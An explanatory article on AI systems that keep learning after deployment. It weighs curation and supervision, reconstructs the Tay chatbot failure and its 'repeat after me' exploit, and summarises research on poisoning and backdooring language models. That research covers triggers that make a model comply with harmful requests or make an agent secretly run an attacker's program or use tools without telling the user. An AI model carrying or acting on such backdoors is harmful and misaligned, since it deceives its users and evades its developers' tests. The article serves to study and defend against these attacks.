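# Human curation of training data and the safety of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

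## Learning after release and the case against it

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system caused by what it encounters during deployment. People learn this way all the time. For example, a new employee makes mistakes in the first week, a colleague points them out, and the employee does better in the second. Most AI systems in public use do not learn after release. Their developers train and test them before release, and the released model then stays the same for as long as it is in service.

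Researchers and companies are trying to build models that keep learning after release, which revives an old worry. A system that learns from the public will learn from whatever people give it, without anyone checking the material first. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is the standard example. Whether the worry is sound depends on how much of the safety of today's models comes from the people who choose their data and oversee their training.

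### How developers make a language model today

A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple units in which every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 survey of the subject, describes what the model knows at the end as a snapshot of its weights. Developers then adjust the weights further, often using people's ratings of the model's answers. Much of the safety training happens at this stage, when the model is taught to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

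After that the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the whole cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on collections of code up to a cutoff date and freezes its weights. Testers check whether it will write malware or help someone exploit a known vulnerability. Programmers then use it for months, accepting some of its suggestions, rejecting others and correcting its errors, but none of this changes CodeBot.

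The developer of a frozen model can still collect user feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and replace the old one with it. This is a batch update, and the model does not change between updates. A live update changes the model during use, with no review before the data alters it.

The gap between collecting data and releasing a new version gives people time to curate the data and supervise the learning. Curation means choosing, filtering, correcting and labelling the data a model learns from. Supervision means people judging a model's outputs or updates in order to steer the learning or stop it. Both guard against ordinary bad data and against data poisoning, in which someone plants data where a model will learn from it in order to change its behaviour.

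Freezing the model also means that testers examine the same model that is released. A keynote to continual-learning researchers, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), warned that many techniques for evaluating models and making them act as their developers intend assume a single static base model.

### What counts as learning

Broadly defined, a continual learner is a system that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Whether a system meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns is a matter of degree. A good continual learner updates constantly, picks up useful knowledge from little experience, and keeps the abilities it already had. Keeping them is hard because a network that trains on new data tends to lose earlier abilities or habits, often suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny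 networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is just as inevitable in modern language models.

Much of the current interest concerns agents, language models that software allows to take actions such as running code or searching the web. Several parts of an agent can undergo persistent updates:

- the weights;
- the context window, which is the text the model can draw on at one time, and which may fill up with records of earlier attempts over a long task;
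- memory banks outside the model, from which software copies relevant entries into the context window;
- the scaffold, meaning the program around the model that decides when to call it and what to do with its output;
- the tools the agent can use, including new ones it writes for itself.

By this standard, continual learning is already common. Coding agents keep notes about a project, and chatbots keep facts about their users. Both are forms of stored memory, meaning text or records that a system keeps between sessions and reads back without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use "continual learning" in this wide sense in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They count memory features among the mechanisms in wide use, along with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context window. They describe changing the weights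 after deployment as still under research.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term more narrowly, to mean only changes to a model's weights. On this view, ChatGPT is not learning when it recalls a user's name, because it is only looking the name up. The distinction matters for safety because people can delete a harmful document from a memory bank, but no one knows how to reliably alter the weights to remove a harmful pattern.

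Some designs don't fit neatly on either side of this line. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen base model. Google's experimental Titans architecture pairs a frozen core with a small memory module that changes its own weights in real time when the input is surprising. Both involve weight changes, but an operator could in principle discard the added part and still have the original model. So how easily a change can be undone probably depends at least as much on whether the developer kept the changed part separate as on whether weights were involved.

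Under the narrow definition, the worry about unchecked data concerns a kind of system that hardly anyone has released. The broad definition also covers note-keeping features that people use every day, which makes it rather hard to believe that all such systems are unsafe. The broad definition is still more useful, provided one says which part of the system changes and who shares the change, because a false note in one customer's memory bank can mislead that customer, whereas a bad weight update to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it.

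### Why developers want systems that keep learning

The simplest reason for a model to keep learning after release is that its knowledge goes out of date. If CodeBot's training ends in January, it won't know about a software library released in March. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lazaridou and colleagues took a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and tested it on news from 2018 and 2019. The model did worse on the recent articles, mostly on names such as "Ardern" and "Khashoggi" and on words that came from social change, such as "MeToo". The researchers found 287 new words that appeared in no document before 2018.

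They then updated the model on the new articles as these arrived. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10 per cent on the recent years but rose by 5 per cent on all the earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the updated model was worse than the original, which is a problem for proposals to keep a model's knowledge current through learning after release.

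Full retraining on old and new data together avoids the loss but takes a great deal of computation. Verwimp and colleagues cite models that took more than 10,000 days of processor time to train, and they define the aim of continual learning as a better trade-off than either full retraining or training on the new data alone. Batch methods that need less computation are also improving. In 2026 Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a second language model turns new facts into artificial news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers for training. The researchers tested it on 41 invented scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers already. Google's Gemma 3 reached 79 per cent accuracy with Synapse and 54 per cent with a rival method. The updated models sometimes garbled exact figures,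 such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and the researchers have not yet tested the method for continuous updates on real news.

Another complaint is that a frozen CodeBot makes the same error on a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a well-known argument on this in 2025. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, question their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and less because of raw intelligence. The post's reply is that stored memory, LoRA and occasional further training would already cover much of what Patel finds lacking, particularly learning a user's preferences, though it concedes that these methods don't allow radical change.

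Learning after release could also make a model better at one particular job. A technology lawyer writing in Mint in 2026 imagines a law firm whose model adjusts its weights to every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a junior's draft. Over time the model would acquire the judgement of the firm's best lawyers, and it could lose abilities irrelevant to the firm. Existing personalisation is more limited. Verwimp and colleagues mention speech recognition that researchers adapted to the names of a user's relatives and to rare medical words like "ecchymoses". Recognition of those words improved greatly, but recognition of everything else got slightly worse, which is a real drawback when the special words make up less than one per cent of speech.

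### The state of the field in late 2026

The expectations that Transformer collected at the start of the year differed widely. Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would last beyond the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

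By late November 2026, nothing on the public record showed Douglas to be right about weight changes. Early in the year Lawfare wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use, and the later column in Mint describes released weights as static. Its author suspects that only safety worries hold the laboratories back, but technical limits seem to matter too. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago and author of a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that existing methods still depend on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. He thought that Nested Learning, a much-praised Google design from November 2025 in which some layers change quickly and others slowly, probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is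 more optimistic, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has a stake in the question, having co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

The commercial product closest to live weight updates is Composer, a model from the coding-assistant company Cursor. Cursor trains it on real user sessions, reasoning that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. A secondary account, *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, reports that Cursor tests each checkpoint and ships it only if the results look healthy. If so, Composer gets very frequent batch updates, with no weight changes during a session and a check, though a largely automatic one, before new weights reach customers.

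Models that alter themselves are still at the laboratory stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November paper from six American universities in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without a training run. The researchers gave it access to its own weights, a set of marked answers to maths problems and a workspace for trying out edits. Of eight reported sessions, three ended in an edit and five in a withdrawal. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on problems the model had not seen. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody has reported a replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

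Meanwhile, much of the field has moved to stored memory and long contexts. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. If a model can work for weeks within one session and keep good notes, weight changes may add little. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI holds a similar view, and wrote that continuing to scale up present systems will produce a result indistinguishable from human learning. But context windows are limited, and language models cope badly with a great many interrelated details inside one. For now, the case against learning after release applies both to the weight changes that companies are working towards and to the memory features they already sell.

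### The argument from unchecked data

Several writers raise parts of that case without setting it out in full. A reconstruction of it needs three premises.

1. Bad data makes bad behaviour.
2. Only human curation and supervision reliably keep bad data out.
3. A system that learns from its users takes in more than people can check.

Therefore a system that learns from its users is unsafe.

Most people accept that bad data tends to produce bad behaviour. Transformer states the common view that if a model updated every time a user gave it feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. How easily they could do this depends on the update rule. A lone troublemaker would have far less influence if the weights shifted a little after thousands of users had given similar feedback than if they shifted after every message. Some bad data comes from people who want to do harm, but some is harmful only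 in aggregate, and a reviewer who looked at single items would have no reason to remove it.

The claim about human curation is the easiest of the three to challenge, because of the word "only". Automatic filters exist, and whether they are good enough is an empirical question. It is also not clear that human checking is what keeps frozen models safe. Their training data comes largely from the internet, in quantities no staff could read. People choose the sources, write the filters and inspect samples, but a great deal still gets past them. However, a frozen model can be tested after it finishes learning and before anyone uses it, and its developers can decide not to release it.

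According to the secondary account, Cursor's training loop uses billions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) from live use. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels, so one billion would be about 12,500 novels. Cursor's cycle lasts five hours, so no team of reviewers could read all of that text. But a company can still examine the new version before customers get it, even if nobody has read the input.

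So the argument needs a premise beyond its three steps, which is that testing the changed system cannot make up for data nobody has read. This is true almost by definition for live updates, since they take effect before any test. For batch updates it is an open question that depends on what tests can catch. The argument is therefore strongest against live changes to weights that many users share. It is weaker against fast batch updates, and weaker still against stored memory that serves one person, who can often read and delete the notes.

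Lambert's objection concerns what companies want from continual learning. He wrote that a quick, personal feedback loop into a company-owned AI system opens the way to "dystopian outcomes", though he would welcome continual learning if companies' incentives were not misaligned. Transformer, which quotes him, gives the example of social media feeds, which already adapt to each user in real time. Even perfect curation to remove bad data would not resolve his concern, because the company itself would decide what to keep.

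### The argument from changing surroundings

Learning systems are usually judged unsafe by comparison with a frozen model on the day of its release, when its tests are recent and its knowledge is current. The case for learning starts from the fact that a system that cannot learn becomes unsafe when its surroundings change. Suppose that in March someone discovers a serious security flaw in a popular software library. A coding assistant whose training ended in January will go on recommending that library, as confidently as before, to everyone who asks. The assistant has become less safe even though nobody has attacked it and its weights have not changed.

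People who run such systems know this problem well. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, an instructional text on an EU-hosted site, warns that a model's performance can degrade after deployment and that monitoring is useless without a plan for responding. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed generalize the point in their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating.

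There is also limited evidence from industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from the engineering company Bosch on 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. Each new configuration was unfamiliar to the prediction model, older ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain each time. Continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent. However, the alternatives were mostly other ways of adapting a model, such as plain further training or a separate model for each configuration. The result is therefore good evidence that how a model learns matters, but weaker evidence that a frozen model would have been dangerous. The study measured maintenance costs rather than injuries, and factory sensor readings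 are very different from messages sent by anonymous strangers.

The counter-argument shows that a system needs updating, but not that the updates must be live or change the weights. The coding assistant would be safe enough if it could look up security notices, or if its developer released a corrected version within days. Whether a system needs live updates depends on how quickly its surroundings change compared with how quickly people can gather new data, check it and release the result. A yearly change in tax rules leaves ample time for a batch update, while a robot near people may have to cope with a change that happened the same day.

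## What happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. Microsoft did not publish Tay's design, and explanations of its behavior differ. The usual one is that hostile users taught Tay to be racist because nobody was checking what it learned, which would make Tay a real example of the argument from unchecked data. Some people who looked closely at the tweets doubted that Tay had learned anything from its users.

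### Launch and shutdown

Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Microsoft's Fuse Labs and Bing teams built Tay using technology from Xiaoice, the company's popular chatbot in China. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American, and people could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It told jokes, played games and commented on selfies. Kati London, the researcher who led its development, said in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Introduces Tay, An AI-Powered Chatbot* that it was "really designed to be entertainment".

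According to the blogger Hobson, Microsoft said that before release it built Tay from public data that the team had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, plus text from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised that Tay would get "smarter" the more people talked to it. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. When BuzzFeed News asked London how the improvement worked, she called it "part of the special sauce" and would not explain.

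Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, which in Thomas's view did it no lasting harm. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever text followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

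Tay's tweets that day included praise of Hitler, denial of the Holocaust and a sexual insult aimed at Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had harassed for years. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets. Neff and Nagy counted more than 93,000 tweets from Tay in all, or nearly 100 a minute, so no team could have read each one before it appeared.

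A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. Tay repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its followers until Microsoft took it down again. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of followers as more than 200,000.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft gave more than one account of the cause. The company called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", in a statement quoted in Fortune on 24 March (Ingram, 2016). The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could describe a quite different cause (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

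Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post on 25 March. He wrote that the team had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it under various conditions before opening it to Twitter. He said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". Thomas complained that Lee never acknowledged the hidden "repeat after me" feature. Lee confirmed that the tests had missed something, but he did not make clear whether users had exploited a fixed feature or Tay's capacity to learn.

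Lee's post also leaves unclear whether Tay learned through live or batch updates. He wrote that through wider use "we expected to learn more and for the AI to get better and better", which fits both equally well. On launch day, a spokesperson had told BuzzFeed News that Microsoft would develop Tay "based on what they are seeing" in people's chats, which sounds more like the work of staff.

### Tweets that users dictated

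Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in three ways. It could have repeated a user's words on command, reused material that Microsoft had put into it before launch, or drawn on something it had learned from earlier users.

There is good evidence that Tay echoed its users. Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictated. An attacker typed the "repeat after me" command, then the phrase, and later circulated a screenshot showing only Tay's reply. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest came from copying users, while Business Insider attributed some but not all to copying. None of them gave a percentage. Ottenheimer admitted that the examples he posted were a small and non-random sample, and Microsoft's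 deletion of tweets must have made counting harder.

Echoing could still have led to learning if Tay had kept the dictated phrases and used them again. Thomas at first wrote that Tay had done this, but he searched for later uses of the phrases, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. He thought the command was a hand-written rule that developers had forgotten to remove. In a follow-up, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to AIML, an old language for writing chatbot rules. That is a plausible guess, but he had no access to Tay's code.

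### Replies that were already there

In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning blogger Smerity argued that Tay was "toxic before human contact". One reply that looked witty was an exact copy of a tweet from a month earlier, and he suspected that most of the replies that attracted attention were near-copies of old text. He thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch.

Descriptions of Xiaoice make this more plausible. Neff and Nagy describe both Tay and Xiaoice as storing past conversations, searching them and ranking possible answers. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine". Nobody has confirmed the commenter's role, but a program of this kind would naturally repeat old text, including text that nobody at Microsoft had read.

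Tay could also answer questions about Hitler before the trolls arrived. BuzzFeed News's reporter, who had a week with Tay before its launch, asked whether it would kill the infant Hitler, and it replied "Of course". Microsoft had restricted Tay's replies on some other subjects. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Thomas also found a rule for questions about Gamergate, the online campaign that had targeted Quinn.

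In the best-known example of Tay's Holocaust denial, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied "It was made up". Those words are harmless in most conversations, such as a chat about a film or a rumour, so even a careful review of the training data would probably have let them through. Microsoft sources said in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that Tay had filters for vulgarity, but the reply contains nothing vulgar. The choice of blocked subjects mattered because Tay needed a rule that recognised the question, like the one for Garner.

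It is impossible to say how many tweets came about this way. Smerity showed one clear duplicate and admitted that he was speculating about the design. Microsoft described its training material only as "public data", so outsiders could not search it for the offending phrases.

### Tweets that Tay might have learned

A common reading is that Tay went beyond echoing its users. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, wrote that Tay at first repeated what trolls said and soon "learned" to say such things without any goading. Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News similarly said in a WRVO interview (2016) that as people put more terrible things into Tay, "it started to take on that personality".

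Much of the support for this comes from Microsoft's descriptions of Tay, and some comes from offensive tweets that followed no "repeat after me" command. Thomas found one in a saved copy of a Twitter thread. A user had asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Echoing can't explain that answer, which looked to Thomas like a clumsy combination of phrases from a large body of text, and the text could have been in Tay before launch.

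Better evidence would be a phrase absent from the original data that one user introduced and Tay later used unprompted with someone else. Thomas quotes a developer who found something close to this in a different chatbot. That chatbot had turned racist a day or two after he activated it, and he traced the change through its logs to one particularly abusive user. Microsoft presumably had similar logs for Tay, but outsiders had only the tweets.

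Later writers still treated learning as established. Rivas and colleagues state that Tay would "learn" a phrase it had repeated, the claim Thomas withdrew. They also write that Tay retrained itself on every new conversation, citing Neff and Nagy. Neff and Nagy do say that Tay learned from Twitter users, but they describe no such retraining and say that explaining Tay's inner workings was not their goal. Rivas and colleagues add that Tay went from liking humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but their own table shows the two tweets were more than twelve hours apart. Two tweets picked from over 93,000 also can't show a trend. A steady rise in unprompted offensive tweets over the day would be much more persuasive, but none of these writers measured that.

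Tay may have learned something. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the word "learning" but described a system that Microsoft had designed to incorporate users' text. If Tay only added that text to a searchable collection, it stored the text without changing any weights. Based on the published evidence, echoing probably accounts for most of the worst tweets and older material for some of the rest, but learning from users is unproven.

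### Xiaoice and Zo

When Microsoft launched Tay, it had been running another chatbot, Xiaoice, in China since 2014 without a comparable public failure. Neff and Nagy report that Xiaoice had 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. The head of its development team claimed that it had entered "a self-learning and self-growing loop". If he was right, a chatbot could learn from millions of users without failing as Tay did, so something besides learning must explain the difference.

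Censorship is one possible explanation for the difference between Xiaoice and Tay. *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that China's controls on speech may have protected Xiaoice, because censors deleted forbidden messages and users risked losing their accounts. In effect, the state would have been curating Xiaoice's input. Neff and Nagy say the Chinese networks were also less public than Twitter, which would have given a troll a smaller audience. Xiaoice's engineers had also had well over a year to find and fix faults. And although Neff and Nagy treat the two programs as functionally similar, there is no evidence that Xiaoice ever had an unguarded echo command. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

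Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, but the two are hard to compare because Tay's design is unpublished and outsiders can't tell what Microsoft changed. Even if Zo had a spotless record, the reason could have been better filters, the removal of the echo command or less learning. Researchers who later built chatbots to ignore trolls published their methods, so their results are easier to interpret.

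### Who was responsible

Commentators in 2016 disagreed about who was to blame as well as about the cause. Scherer thought the press had focused on the trolls and criticized Tay's designers too little. The Markkula Center complained that many stories left out the deliberate attack and presented Tay as a mirror of online conversation. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found that some people saw it as a victim of human nastiness and others as a warning of machines out of control.

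Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, blamed Microsoft. She considered it a design flaw that people could teach a chatbot to be racist, and a large oversight to release one on Twitter, which had a history of harassment. Thomas blamed poor quality control. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Bryson (2016) argued that chatbots should never carry moral responsibility and praised Microsoft for accepting "full responsibility" in Lee's post. Neff and Nagy read the same post as blaming users, and it contains both messages.

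Scherer also considered what should happen when a system really does learn bad behaviour. Developers can't write down every rule of politeness in advance, and restricting what a system learns may also keep out good lessons. Blaming the users is also hard, because the behaviour may come from thousands of small lessons, some from people who meant no harm. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. That seems right, since the developer controls the filters and logs and can switch the system off.

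### Whether a frozen Tay would have failed

Tay is a poor example of the danger of learning after release, although people cite it for that more than for anything else. If Microsoft had frozen Tay on the morning of its launch, the "repeat after me" command would still have worked, and so would any reply that came from older text. Freezing it would have prevented only the tweets that Tay had learned from users, and the evidence for those is the weakest.

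Tay is a better example of the limits of testing. Microsoft's staff chose and filtered its data, ran user studies and stress-tested the result, but still missed a three-word command that the public found on the first day. Supervision before release can fail in the same way for a chatbot that never learns. A check on Tay's outgoing tweets might have caught the dictated abuse whatever its source, but it would have had to be automatic to keep up with nearly 100 tweets a minute.

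None of this makes learning from the public safe. Tay was online for less than a day, and trolls who could use a command to make it say anything they liked had little reason to try the slower work of changing what it said to other people. The developer's chatbot that picked up racism from one user could apparently be spoiled in that way. Researchers have since measured how much hostile input it takes to spoil modern language models, in experiments where they control both the data and the update.

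## How hostile users can poison a model that learns from them

In experiments on data poisoning, researchers write the hostile data themselves, train one model with it and another without it, and compare the two. Outsiders could never make that comparison with Tay. Researchers have run these experiments on training text, user ratings and stored memories. Poisoning is older than language models. Spam filters that learn from people's reports have always had to cope with false ones, and by 2023 researchers were already poisoning the kind of human ratings that companies use to train chatbots.

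### From one user to everyone

Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, learned from the programmers who use it. They write messages to it, rate its answers, correct its code and, if it keeps notes between sessions, influence what it records. A hostile programmer could misuse any of these. Corrections give a user the most control, because the user writes the exact text that the model may learn to produce. Ratings give much less, since a user can only approve or reject something the model has written. Messages fall in between, because a user can put anything in them, but developers often train a model only on the replies and treat the messages as context.

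CodeBot's developer would log the sessions and choose some of them for training. The hostile programmer can't control that choice, but can improve the odds of being included by supplying a lot of material or opening several accounts. Training then adjusts the weights a little for each example. A correction makes the corrected text more probable in similar situations, an upvote makes the approved answer more probable, and a downvote makes the rejected answer less probable. The weights contain no record of who supplied which example.

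Because all of CodeBot's customers use the same weights, the damage reaches people who had nothing to do with the attack. With an update cycle as fast as Cursor's, it could reach them the same day if it got past the company's tests. If the developer instead gave each customer a separate LoRA add-on, the damage would affect only the customer who caused it.

Stored memory can be private or shared by a whole team. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that save facts from a group's conversation in one shared store. A message from any member, or from a stolen account, can then affect the answers colleagues get.

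### What attackers try to achieve

Trolls who flood a chatbot with abuse are usually attempting general degradation, which means making the chatbot worse for everyone on every subject. This attack takes a lot of data, because the hostile examples contradict nearly everything other users supply, and people soon notice when it works.

A more careful attacker might plant a targeted false belief, such as that the stock market crashed when it didn't. The model would answer most questions as before, and only people who asked about the stock market would get the false answer. Few examples from other users would contradict the false belief unless the subject was popular.

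A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the bad behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers poisoned 2 per cent of a set of examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on over 90 per cent of requests that contained the phrase and on almost none of the others, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found a model that refused as it should.

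### The proportional picture

The simplest way to think about poisoning is to treat learning as taking an average. If a share *e* of the data has value *a*, and the rest averages *m*, the learned average is

(1 − *e*)*m* + *ea*.

A hypothetical chatbot learns how rude to be by averaging examples scored from 0 (courteous) to 10 (abusive). Ordinary users' examples average 1, and trolls' examples always score 10. If trolls supply 1 per cent of the data, the chatbot learns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a change nobody would notice. If they supply 10 per cent, it learns 1.9.

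The trolls move the average by *e*(*a* − *m*), so their influence shrinks in proportion to their share. A thousand abusive examples among 100,000 make up 1 per cent and move the average by 0.09. Among 10 million, they make up 0.01 per cent and move it by 0.0009. If this picture were right, a popular service would be fairly safe, because its honest users would outweigh the hostile ones.

Much of the earlier research reported the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the dataset. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of preference data (people's judgements of which answers are better) was enough to shift a model's output. If that percentage holds for larger datasets, a company with a million such judgements would have to overlook at least 10,000 hostile ones for an attack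 to succeed.

### Why the number of examples can matter more than the share

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed proportion of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, as is normal. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

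The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. By the end of training, the rise was over 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

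The averaging formula fails here because a language model learns what text tends to follow other text, rather than a single average over all its data. If the trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, then *e* is 1 among documents that contain the phrase, and the formula gives *a*. Adding a billion clean documents without the phrase wouldn't change that result. For the same reason, the model still writes normally when the phrase is absent.

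This doesn't explain why it took 250 documents rather than 25. The pattern has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn it, and larger models generally need fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from the extra clean text. In another experiment, with a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they put many into each training step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates in the same direction, but they leave this for others to test.

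They also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is a better guide to learning after release, because both start from a finished model. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. A similar experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern.

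Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. Earlier work had found that more harmful behaviour was harder to plant. The experiments also stopped before the safety training that a commercial model would go through.

When Souly and colleagues went on training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. In a system that keeps learning after deployment, honest use might therefore weaken old backdoors, but a hostile user could keep adding poison. It is unknown which effect would be stronger, because the researchers stopped adding poison before the clean training began.

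### How many examples different behaviours need

The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to plant a much more dangerous behavior. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on text that included a small amount of poison, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All the later training, including safety training, used clean data. When a successfully poisoned agent met the trigger, it would download and run a program that the attacker controlled.

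When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, the largest agent did this on 92.7 per cent of test requests if the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, but on only 10.5 per cent if it was a rare string of characters. Both figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was bad. They reasoned that a real agent would meet the trigger many times.

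At that rate there were about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It shows that a backdoor can survive clean safety training, which Souly and colleagues had left open, and that larger models were easier to poison in this range of sizes. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model and 51.9 per cent for the middle one.

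Poisoned documents that stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. With the file-path trigger, the prose succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time and the conversations 3.2 per cent. The researchers think that later training overwrites a way of responding that the model has copied more easily than a claim it has learned as fact. If they are right, a hostile user's messages wouldn't have to resemble the behaviour they were meant to cause.

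*SilentCall* (2026) tests more cleanly whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The backdoor made an agent use one of its tools without telling the user. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, success depended on the random starting point of the training, and the usual measure of training progress did not show which runs had produced a backdoor.

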